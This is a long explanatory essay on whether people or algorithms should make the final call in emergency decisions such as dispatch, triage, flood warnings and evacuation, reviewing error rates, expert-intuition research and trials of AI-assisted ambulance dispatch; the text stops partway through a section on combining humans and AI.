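# Whether a machine or a human should make the final call in life-or-death emergency decisions

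## What is the final call in an emergency, and who has it now?

Emergency services decide whom to send help to, whom to treat first, and when to warn or evacuate a town. In each case, the final call is the decision that is acted on without anyone else's approval. Traditionally, a person has made it. Software now forecasts the spread of wildfires, ranks emergency calls by urgency and drafts warnings. In a few places it also triggers the action itself, with automatic earthquake alerts the best-known example. How far that should go is a question for civil protection, the public work of preventing, preparing for and responding to disasters that threaten a population.

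*Who makes the final decision?* (Johannssen, 2020) draws on the work of Benjamin Scharte and Kevin Kohler, two risk researchers at ETH Zurich. An algorithm might cause fewer casualties overall than a human would, yet decide some individual cases in ways people find unacceptable. Scharte and Kohler think that how much an algorithm should decide depends on the context, but that where lives are at stake, humans should play a part and machines should not act fully on their own. Playing a part could mean anything from having to approve every siren to only being able to switch it off.

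### The decisions at issue

The table shows the usual pattern. Countries divide these powers differently, and the times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatch: what help to send to a caller | A dispatcher, often with a scripted set of questions | A minute or two |
| Triage: whom to treat first when not all can be served at once | A nurse in the emergency department, a paramedic at a disaster scene | Minutes in hospital, under a minute per patient at the scene |
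| Warning: whether to alert the public | A forecasting office or an emergency manager; for earthquakes, software | Seconds for an earthquake, minutes for a tornado, hours or days for a large river |
| Evacuation: whether to move people out | An elected official or incident commander; for a hospital, usually its management | Minutes ahead of a fast wildfire, days ahead of a hurricane |
| Allocation: where scarce rescue teams or treatment go | An incident commander, or senior doctors for intensive-care beds | Minutes to hours, with later revisions |

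Several people may work on one decision, but only the last of them has the final call. Before a hurricane, a forecaster predicts the surge, an emergency manager (the official who plans and coordinates the response to a disaster) recommends an evacuation, and a mayor or governor orders it. In ambulance dispatch, one person answers the phone and sends the ambulance, but a script turns the caller's answers into a priority code, so the people who wrote the script have already made much of the judgement.

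### One flood siren, three arrangements

A river town might use software that estimates, from an upstream gauge and rain radar, the probability that water will reach the houses. When the estimate passes a set level, called the threshold, the system either raises an alert or acts, depending on how the town has divided the authority to decide.

- Human in the loop: the duty officer's phone rings and shows her the forecast. The siren stays silent until she approves it.
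- Human on the loop: the phone rings and a five-minute countdown starts. The siren sounds at the end unless she stops it.
- Human out of the loop: the siren sounds at once, with no person routinely watching. The officer hears it when everyone else does.

The officer has the final call only with a human in the loop. On the loop, the software has it and she keeps an override, the power to stop its action. (Plain decision support stands further back: the system advises, a person decides, and no siren hangs on the software at all.)

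If the officer is asleep or out of signal, a system with a human in the loop sounds no siren, so the town gets no warning of a real flood. A system with a human on the loop sounds the siren anyway, which wakes the town needlessly if the forecast was wrong. Choosing between the two is partly a choice of which mistake to risk when nobody answers. This is a realistic case, because more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, as Greenberg and Anderson (2026) note in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*.

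A countdown also takes time, and an earthquake alert arrives seconds before the shaking. Pausing for objections would use up the warning, so an officer nominally on the loop would have no practical chance to stop the alert.

Even out of the loop, a human has decided something. Somebody chose the threshold, and the choice contains a judgement about harm. Call the harm of a needless alarm C, and the extra harm a flood does when nobody warned the town M. At an estimated probability p, sounding the siren does less expected harm than silence when

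p × M > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + M).

A council that considers an unwarned flood 19 times as bad as a needless alarm should sound the siren when the chance of a flood reaches 5%. If it considers the flood only four times as bad, it should wait until the chance reaches 20%. Someone has to choose this ratio, because no gauge can measure it. Whoever chooses it has time to consult others, but the choice applies to every future night, and they can't know that campers will be sleeping on the river bank on one of them. The officer on duty that night may well know about the campers, but she has only five minutes to decide.

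The ETH researchers' problem arises here. People can choose a threshold by its results over many floods, but a family that lost someone will ask about the night that person died. The threshold also explains only part of what the machine does. If the system learned from past data, nobody wrote the rule that gives 4% one evening and 6% the next.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alert for an emergency that isn't happening. A miss is an emergency that the system or person fails to recognise. In an invented example, software screens 1,000 emergency calls, 40 of them about a cardiac arrest, and flags the calls it rates as arrests.

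| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiac arrest | 36 | 4 (misses) | 40 |
| Something else | 96 (false alarms) | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the software catches, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves alone, here 864 of 960, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real, here 36 of 132, or about 27%. So a crew that answers this software's alerts will find no cardiac arrest nearly three times out of four, even though its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

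This happens because arrests are rare. Other calls outnumber them by 24 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of those calls produces more alarms than correctly flagging nine-tenths of the arrests. If only 10 of the 1,000 calls were arrests, the same software would catch 9 of them and raise 99 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 8%. Disasters such as dam failures are far rarer than that.

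Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 39 of the 40 arrests and raise 240 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 97.5%, specificity would fall to 75%, and only 14% of alerts would be real. Accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, doesn't show this tradeoff. Software that never raised an alert would miss every arrest but still be 96% accurate, because 960 of every 1,000 calls don't involve an arrest.

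### What emergency managers have and use in 2026

The most complete recent account comes from the United States. In December 2025, the Markle Foundation launched AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE), working with the research organisation RAND and with Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute. All three published their findings on 4 August 2026. RAND looked at what companies sell, and Greenberg and Anderson, for Aspen Digital, asked practitioners what they need and use.

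*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a RAND report (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), identifies 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could serve the field. About 53% of the products support disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparation, with some overlap. About half were either built for emergency management or had a documented use in it. More than 40% were general-purpose products not designed for it. The largest category is situational awareness, which means monitoring hazards and sharing information about them. It includes satellite and drone imagery, local weather forecasts, and software that scans news and social media.

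In products for public warning, protective action and evacuation, Jensen and colleagues found AI mostly at the front end, where it detects triggers, models how a fire or flood will progress, drafts and translates messages, and plans routes. It also analyses data such as traffic. Fixed rules or human action still largely handled delivering the alert, issuing the order and moving the people. This often means there is a human in the loop, but a fixed rule can also act without one. For example, no one makes the final call when a siren goes off automatically because the river has passed three metres, whether or not the system is called AI.

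Jensen and colleagues also saw AI assistants appearing in the software used to run emergency operations centres. The assistants answer questions in ordinary language, summarise incoming reports and draft briefings. An official who works from such a summary still makes the final call, but bases it on facts the software selected.

Giving these products more authority faces practical obstacles. Most need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut, and 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. An office that relied on such a product for evacuation decisions would need someone who could decide without it. The count covers products on the market. The researchers worked almost entirely from public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and did not observe which offices use the products or how well they perform.

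For data on access to AI, Jensen and colleagues relied mainly on IAEM's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), a joint study by the International Association of Emergency Managers, federal and professional partners and Argonne National Laboratory. Only 11% of state offices and 11% of local offices had an AI resource in-house, though 58% of state offices had some form of access. Local offices serving more than 500,000 residents were more than twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Over 1,700 emergency managers responded, but the response rate among local jurisdictions was only about 24%. Offices too busy to answer a survey are probably also too busy to adopt new software, so the local figures may overstate access. Those figures are also more than a year old, so they could instead understate current access.

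Greenberg and Anderson give more detail on use, drawn from workshops and interviews with 49 people in 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. The most common tools were large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, which participants used for research, note-taking, translation, exercise scenarios and incident action plans. Some had an approved tool, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts and entered only public information because they did not fully understand how the provider stored what they entered. Managers in organisations without an approved model worried that less experienced staff would overlook errors and base recommendations on them. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) describes adoption as uneven and informal, which is consistent with these accounts.

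Participants also named 40 uses they considered promising, most often in gathering and analysing information. A few come closer to the final call. Software could spot when a plan calls for action, or automate parts of the alert process. One city was already building dispatch software that automates notifications, like the flood siren, but leaves the approval to a person. Another use on the list reverses the usual check by having software validate human actions against set criteria.

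### Why professionals want a person to decide

The common position in the field is that AI should advise the people who make the decisions. Greenberg and Anderson make "human-in-the-loop" one of their guiding principles, meaning that AI augments human judgement and public officials stay accountable for decisions that draw on AI. Greenberg told StateScoop, a news site on state government, that AI is "an augmentation tool, not a replacement tool". An opinion column, HSToday's *The AI for Disasters + Emergencies (AIDE) Report*, counts decision-making among the things only humans can do.

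These are statements of principle more than arguments. In Greenberg and Anderson's mild working example, an experienced planner checks a language model's assessment of plans against established criteria. The planner can reread the document, so we can't infer how well the same check would work on a decision to sound a siren with five minutes left.

*Integrating AI into Civil Protection* (Kohler and Scharte, 2020) gives two reasons for caution about AI: wrong decisions can cost lives, and algorithms that learn from large datasets have the least data on rare, severe events. Models have improved enormously since 2020, but data on catastrophic dam failures is still scarce, though simulation may fill part of the gap. Kohler and Scharte also describe how, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, companies that combined AI filtering of news with travel data and expert assessment alerted clients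 to the outbreak in Wuhan before the World Health Organization did. People still had to judge how serious the automated alerts were. Kohler and Scharte warn that relying on AI to run systems such as a power grid makes operators passive, even though they must understand the system well enough to step in if it fails.

That warning weakens the case for a human check, since a person whom automation has made passive is a poor safeguard. People also make mistakes without automation. Greenberg and Anderson want officials to keep the decision, but they report that those officials' systems cannot exchange data, that staff piece information together by hand, and that high-stakes decisions rest on analysis that is "inherently prone to error". Workshop participants told them they feared failing to act, or acting wrongly, because they had misread the important signals in the noise. This testimony includes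 no error rates. Finding out whether software would do better than a dispatcher or a duty officer requires measuring the sensitivity and specificity of both on the same cases.

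## Do algorithms judge emergencies better than experienced people?

Psychologists have tested people and algorithms on the same cases since the mid-twentieth century, mostly outside emergency work, and the algorithms have usually done better. Researchers who interviewed experts about real emergencies were much more impressed by people, but they rarely measured how accurate the experts were.

### How fire commanders decide

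In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), they identified 156 moments at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. The officers compared options at only 18 and had to invent a response at the other 11. They estimated that nearly four-fifths of the decisions took less than a minute.

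Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The officer recognizes a familiar pattern, and one plausible action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out, and if he foresees no problem, he gives the order. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the action, and if that doesn't fix it, he turns to the next most plausible action. He chooses the first action he expects to work, without asking whether it is the best.

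One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect didn't match an ordinary house fire.

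The interviews show how experienced officers reach decisions, but the researchers didn't set out to measure how often those decisions are right. The officers spoke from memory, and the researchers sometimes had to suggest alternatives because the officers couldn't think of any. The researchers also couldn't interview officers who had died because they stayed in a house like that one until the floor gave way.

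### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, later worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only where the environment offers reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and good feedback to learn them. Feeling sure of a hunch is not a good guide to whether it is right, because a hunch based on skill can feel exactly the same as one based on a crude mental shortcut.

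House fires meet both conditions fairly well, because they usually give reliable cues and quick feedback. One of the officers Klein studied sprayed what he took for the seat of a fire and waited for the white smoke that shows the water is working. When none appeared after about 30 seconds, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was. Nurses in neonatal intensive care also learn from many similar cases, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how.

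Other emergency decisions offer less chance to learn. A dispatcher takes thousands of calls but may never find out what was wrong with most of the patients. An official who can order an evacuation may face that choice only a few times in a career, and can draw the wrong lesson from the outcomes. If one threatening storm in 50 turns into a disaster, an official who never evacuates anyone will seem right 49 times out of 50, and will probably grow more confident each time.

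Kahneman and Klein use the term "wicked" for environments in which people learn false lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was good at predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

They also think most professionals are expert in some parts of their work and not in others. A fire captain may be very good at judging a house fire but have no special insight into whether a wildfire will reach the town tomorrow. So a service can't decide who should have the final call from years of experience alone; it needs to know what the person has had a chance to practise.

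### Formulas against experts

The case against expert judgement goes back to 1954, when the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians discussing an individual forgot the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in general.

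A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg points to another cause. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula for each clinician that copied how they weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they imitated. Since the formulas contained no extra knowledge about diagnosis, their advantage was consistency. A formula gives the same answer to the same scores every time, while a person may judge the same file differently on another day. A large 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth strongly supported this explanation.

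Dispatchers may also be inconsistent, especially towards the end of a night shift. But these experiments suited formulas better than many emergencies do. The information had already been written down as numbers, and a formula can't use a cue, such as a house being too quiet, unless somebody has noticed and recorded it. Clinical psychology is also one of the fields in which long experience has often failed to produce skill, so the fact that formulas beat clinical psychologists is weak evidence that they would beat a good fire captain.

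Researchers in the two traditions also define a good decision-maker differently. In Klein's approach, someone usually counts as an expert if respected colleagues consider them one. Meehl asked whether a formula could do better with the same information. The best officer in a department can still judge less accurately than a formula, and Klein couldn't tell from his interviews whether that was the case.

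### A test on ambulance calls

*A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) compared software with the nurses who answer ambulance calls in Uppsala, Sweden. The nurses work through scripted questions and give each patient one of four priorities. The software used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The researchers trained it on data from 24,608 patients from 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 13,595 from 2018.

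The concordance index measures how well each method ranked patients by risk. It is the chance that the method rated a randomly chosen patient who died within two days as more urgent than one who didn't, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Critical care here means admission to intensive care or death in hospital.

| Outcome | Nurses' priority | Software using call data | NEWS | Software using ambulance data |
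| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital admission | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a widely used points system based on vital signs such as pulse and breathing. An ambulance crew has to reach the patient to measure these, so the nurses on the phone didn't have the score. NEWS predicted critical care and early death more accurately than the call-based software, which suggests that better information can matter more than a cleverer method.

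The nurses were at some disadvantage because four priority levels produce many ties. Spangler and colleagues therefore also used the call-based score alone to sort the 2018 patients into four groups of the same sizes as the nurses' groups. In the top-priority group, 14.6% of patients went on to need critical care under the nurses' sorting, compared with 22.2% under the software's. In the lowest-priority group, the figures were 4.4% and 1.0%. That group had 1,353 patients, so the nurses gave the lowest priority to about 60 patients who went on to need critical care, and the software would have given it to about 14.

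This is good evidence that the software predicted hospital outcomes better, but predicting them wasn't quite the nurses' job. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an ambulance immediately but, once treated, may need little hospital care. On measures of what ambulance crews did for patients, the software mostly did worse than the nurses. In its lowest-priority group, 6.1% of patients had travelled to hospital with lights and sirens, compared with 1.7% in the nurses' lowest group. A service that wants to replace the nurses' priorities would first have to decide whether a priority should predict hospital outcomes or what ambulance crews do.

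The software also depended on the nurses. It used the answers they had entered and the priority that the existing scripted system recommended. It did not have to talk to frightened callers or judge whether their answers made sense. The nurses' decisions may also have changed the outcomes used to judge them, because the data don't show whether a patient survived only because an ambulance came quickly.

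Even a better ranking may be a poor basis for refusing help. To catch 95% of the patients who died within two days, the call-based score would have had to flag 70% of everyone else. About 12 in every 1,000 patients died that soon, so catching 11 of them would mean flagging about 690 others. An ambulance service could use the score to decide whom to reach first when ambulances are short, but it couldn't safely use the score to tell most callers to stay at home.

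Spangler and colleagues warn that their models probably wouldn't work well in another region without retraining, and they recommend using the score as one factor in a wider assessment. A trial in Copenhagen tested a separate question, whether dispatchers make better decisions on cardiac-arrest calls when they have a machine's advice.

### The Cranfield result

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI agent from researchers at Cranfield University in England and their colleagues was 38.93% more accurate than human operators with disaster experience. The agent was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%, a gap of about 25 percentage points. The 38.93% figure is that gap as a share of the people's score.

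The "human operators" gave 61 responses to an online survey. Thirty came from volunteers, 19 from disaster victims and only 12 from "stakeholders", meaning people involved in rescue or relief operations. The researchers recruited participants through social media and close contacts.

Each simulated scenario had five steps. Participants looked at Twitter posts and their pictures and judged whether they were informative, what kind of humanitarian need they concerned and how severe the damage was. They then judged damage in a satellite image and a drone image. At any step they could ask for another example, for a small deduction in points. Participants did not make response decisions, such as where to send a boat or whether to evacuate a street.

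The AI system did the same task in two stages. First, image and text classifiers using ResNet-50, a 2015 image-recognition design, estimated how likely each label was. Then an agent trained by trial and error (Advantage Actor-Critic) chose a label. The people didn't see the classifiers' estimates.

An answer was correct if it matched the dataset's label, but some labels were odd because the researchers had merged categories to simplify the task. They counted minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as "building no damage" in drone images. The classifiers could learn these conventions from tens of thousands of examples, while the people had a short training section. Someone who sensibly chose "no damage" for a lightly damaged house would have been marked wrong on the satellite image and right on the drone image.

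The stakeholders scored 65% and the victims 66%. If relief experience made no difference, the task probably wasn't testing relief workers' skills. Dcruz and colleagues also report that the agent got a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 test scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 1.4 they give for the same agent. The study is some evidence that trained software can sort disaster images into a dataset's categories better than people new to those categories, but it is very weak evidence about who should run a disaster response.

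### Plans, forecasts and aid

Many accuracy figures in this field come from tests without a human comparison. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of people and AI working together. One system in the review classified disaster videos with up to 73% accuracy, but an emergency manager can't tell from that figure alone whether to prefer the system to an experienced analyst.

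DisasterResponseGPT, a language model supplied with disaster-response guidelines, drafts several response plans within seconds for people to check. This is faster than a planning team, but to find out whether the plans are better, researchers would have to put the model's plans and a team's through the same exercise, with judges who don't know which is which. Tests of language models on triage need similar care, because a written case description supplies the symptoms, whereas a paramedic at a train crash has to find them first.

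Weather forecasts are easier to evaluate, because anyone can later check where the storm went. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a rapid review by European academics for the European Commission, reports that AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional computer models at forecasts of up to ten days, including for some aspects of extreme weather, such as the tracks of tropical cyclones.

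Official hurricane forecasters consult several models before they issue a forecast, so an AI model that outperforms one of those models hasn't necessarily outperformed the forecasters. A fair test would compare the AI and official forecasts for each storm at the same number of hours ahead. Even if the AI forecasts were more accurate, that wouldn't show that the model could decide whether to evacuate a hospital, because that decision also depends on how many patients can survive the journey.

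For some decisions, researchers can't agree on what would count as a correct answer. Aid agencies want to know which communities are most vulnerable, but no instrument measures vulnerability directly. SAPEA describes a comparison in Burkina Faso of two methods that used the same datasets, one starting from theories of vulnerability and the other looking for patterns in the data. Many communities that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other, and nobody can count the errors to find out which method was right.

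### Why a good average can fail in a new disaster

Software can be more accurate than an experienced officer overall and still do worse in rare emergencies. Suppose 990 of 1,000 floods are familiar and ten are unlike any on record. The software judges 95% of the familiar floods correctly but only two of the ten new ones, while the officer judges 90% of the familiar floods and six of the new ones correctly. Overall, the software is right about 94% of the time and the officer about 90%. If the new floods are the ones that kill hundreds of people, the town might still be safer with the officer deciding.

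Testing on real data may not reveal the problem, because the worst disasters are rare and the test set may contain none. Some methods also fail predictably on cases outside the range of their training data. A standard decision-tree model, of the type used in Uppsala, sorts cases into branches and gives every case in a branch the same estimate. If the river never rises above four metres in the training data, the model has no separate branch for six metres, so it treats a six-metre flood much like the highest one in that data.

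Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. SAPEA lists climate change and human activity as causes. Responses to a crisis can alter the data too. A new flood wall changes which water levels are dangerous, and an evacuation changes where people's phones are. A model that learned the old patterns may keep applying them, and the resulting errors won't appear in its earlier test results.

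The error is worse if the software also gives a confident probability. A model is well calibrated if floods happen on about 5% of the nights when it estimates a 5% chance. SAPEA reports that some advanced models are poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident when they are wrong, particularly when the data has changed. A town might sound its siren when the model estimates at least a 5% chance of flooding. If the true chance tonight is 20% but the model estimates 1%, the siren stays silent, however carefully the council chose the threshold.

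Experience can also fail when an emergency is unfamiliar. One incident in Klein's study was a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters had never faced anything like it, and Klein and colleagues concluded that they couldn't be considered experts in that situation. The firefighters compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, against 10 of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually brought in consultants.

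So a new kind of disaster weakens the case for both algorithms and experienced people. The pumping-station officers could at least recognise that they needed help, and the officer in the burning house noticed that something didn't fit. People don't always manage this, since they can be just as confident when they are wrong. But software needs an equivalent, such as a reliable alert that a case is outside its training data, before anyone can safely let it decide without supervision.

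Conventional models provide another check. A flood model based on the physics of moving water can often extrapolate to levels that nobody has recorded. SAPEA recommends combining such models with AI because they tend to fail in different ways. If the AI forecasts a dry night and the physical model forecasts a flood, the disagreement is a reason to call someone.

### Which tasks suit AI

SAPEA concluded in a December 2025 review that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, especially in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. These tasks include environmental monitoring, early warning, assessing damage from satellite images and processing social media posts. SAPEA considers people better at judging whether a source is reliable, particularly in a conflict where someone may be spreading false information. It adds that people have local knowledge that no dataset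 contains. It advises against relying on AI when a crisis has no precedent, local context is decisive, the choice is moral, or the work depends on trust between people.

Parts of this list may already be out of date. The weaknesses it gives for language models include inventing facts and offering a narrow range of answers, which is a problem when planners must consider unlikely scenarios. Those findings come from research published in 2025 or earlier, little of it on crises, and the models have improved since. Forecasting of unprecedented storms is also improving, and SAPEA itself notes progress in getting models to apply what they have learned to new conditions. The uses of AI for warning and evacuation products that RAND reported in August 2026 still fit the list.

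Other weaknesses don't depend much on how capable the model is. A model can't account for a footbridge that always floods first if nobody has entered that information, although a language model could now prompt people for it. SAPEA also doubts that AI has any mandate to make moral choices. Even if a future system could predict exactly how many people each evacuation plan would save, it might still have no authority to decide who is evacuated last.

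## Does a person with the last word improve on the machine?

When software advises and a person decides, each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. This works only if the person can tell good advice from bad, sometimes within seconds. Two randomised trials in ambulance dispatch have tested this arrangement on real calls, with different results.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

In Copenhagen, software monitored emergency calls and estimated every second the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested whether its alerts helped dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, recognise cardiac arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can tell the caller how to give chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

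The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the estimate passed the threshold, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. In about half of these calls, a conspicuous message appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the rest, the system hid the alert but recorded its time. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a physician.

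Most of the 5,242 calls in the trial did not involve a cardiac arrest. After excluding these and some others, such as calls in which someone had already started resuscitation, the researchers had 654 confirmed arrests to compare. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. If the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (P = .15), so the trial gives no firm evidence that they helped.

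The alerts didn't make dispatchers faster either. They took 1.72 minutes on average to recognise an arrest with the alert and 1.70 minutes without it. Counting from when the system generated the alert, they took about 20 seconds if it was shown and 22 seconds if it was hidden.

The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged, which left room for a gain of at most 9.5. By a rough calculation, the result fits anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The same dispatchers also took calls both with and without alerts, so they may have learned something from the alerts and applied it to the calls without them.

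Even so, the software had something to offer. It processed 169,049 calls during the trial, of which 1,110 involved an arrest. It flagged 85.0% of these arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. (The dispatchers' figure is lower here because it includes arrests that the software missed, which were probably harder to recognise.)

### Were the dispatchers wrong to ignore it?

Only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, because about one call in 152 involved a cardiac arrest. The software raised no alert for 97.4% of the other calls, but the remaining 2.6% produced about 4,370 false alarms, compared with about 940 correct alerts. When dispatchers identified a cardiac arrest themselves, they were right 55.8% of the time.

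If dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert, they would have found 54 more arrests: 22 that they missed with the alert on the screen and 32 that they missed with it hidden. The service would also have sent 1,519 more full-response ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest, a 2.7% increase in ambulances travelling with lights and sirens. Over the 16 months, that is about three more ambulances a day and one more arrest found every nine days.

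The 17.8% figure overstates how useful the alerts were, because many of the correct ones concerned arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. An alert can change the outcome only when the dispatcher disagrees with it. The disagreements were the 54 arrests that dispatchers missed and the 1,519 false alerts that hadn't already led to a full response, so the software was right in about 3.4% of them and the dispatcher in the rest.

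The dispatcher might still have done better to follow the machine's alert. A service should send the full response, by the threshold formula used for the flood siren, if it considers a missed arrest more than 28 times as bad as a needless response. Many people would consider it that bad, at least when ambulances are plentiful. But on a busy night a needless response could delay help for someone else, and Blomberg and colleagues didn't estimate that harm. They also didn't report how many of the 54 patients would have survived if the dispatcher had recognised the arrest.

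People who receive many false alerts often start to ignore the real ones too, a problem called alert fatigue. This would be a natural response to the Copenhagen system, though the trial didn't measure whether dispatchers ignored more alerts over time. Dispatchers might act more often on alerts from a more selective system. If the software had caught the same cardiac arrests but raised no alert on 99% of other calls, about 36% of its alerts would have been real.

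### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, called MADLAD, in Uppsala and neighbouring Västmanland. The trial used a later version of the Uppsala software, which now also drew on the nurses' free-text notes. It covered situations in which several patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. All the patients were adults who, in a nurse's assessment, needed an ambulance but not urgently.

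When an ambulance became available, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. The system calculated their risk scores and randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. It marked the patient with the highest score in one group and hid the scores in the other. In both groups, the dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls before deciding, and they could disregard any marking.

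The researchers checked whether the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, calculated from vital signs the crew measured later. It did in 68.3% of the 660 situations with the marking and 62.5% of the 585 without it. The odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.28 times as high with the marking. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, because ties counted as correct. So the marking nearly doubled the improvement over chance, but the first ambulance still often went to the wrong patient.

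The statistical evidence is fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which means no effect, to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the trial had to go into a doctoral thesis. They also estimated some missing vital signs by a partly random method, and repeating it with different random numbers could make the result statistically insignificant.

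The dispatchers and nurses followed the software's marking 80.9% of the time and overrode it the other 19.1%. The researchers estimate that if they had always followed it, 72.2% of choices would have been correct, 3.9 points more than they achieved. This suggests that when they overrode the software, they were right about 20 percentage points less often than it would have been.

But the early warning score doesn't capture everything a nurse might have heard on the phone. The dispatchers had also left out cases where location or conditions at the scene should affect the choice, such as a patient outdoors at risk of hypothermia. The 72.2% therefore applies only to cases that people had already screened, and it doesn't show what would happen if the software assigned every ambulance.

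The Swedish dispatchers may have used the advice, when those in Copenhagen apparently didn't, partly because it was easier to follow. In Sweden, an ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, and the dispatcher had asked for the comparison. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared during a phone call, was usually wrong and required a resource-intensive response. Some Swedish dispatchers may even have repeated the comparison when the system hid the marking, which could explain why the groups were unequal in size.

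### Decisions in the trauma room

Like ambulance dispatchers, clinicians in one study did better with advice but still did worse than the advice itself. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 American doctors and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children, based on real ones. The clinicians had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had about 90 seconds to hear each case and 30 more to finish answering.

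Participants had no help with some cases. For others, a display summarised the child's injuries and vital signs, sometimes followed by a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The cases were deliberately difficult and borderline, and without help the clinicians were right about 55% of the time. With the summary and recommendations, they were right 64% to 68% of the time, depending on whether they settled on an answer before or after the case presentation ended. Their odds of being right were 1.80 times as high as without help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), and they took no longer to decide. But someone who copied every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

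The clinicians mostly lost those extra points by sticking to their first impressions. In about a third of the decisions with recommendations available, they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. When they saw a correct recommendation after choosing a wrong answer, they switched to the right answer 15 times and kept the wrong one 51 times. They switched to a wrong answer after an incorrect recommendation only twice. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations, and some worried that rejecting one could cause legal trouble later.

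### When the combination beats both

These results fit a wider pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores.

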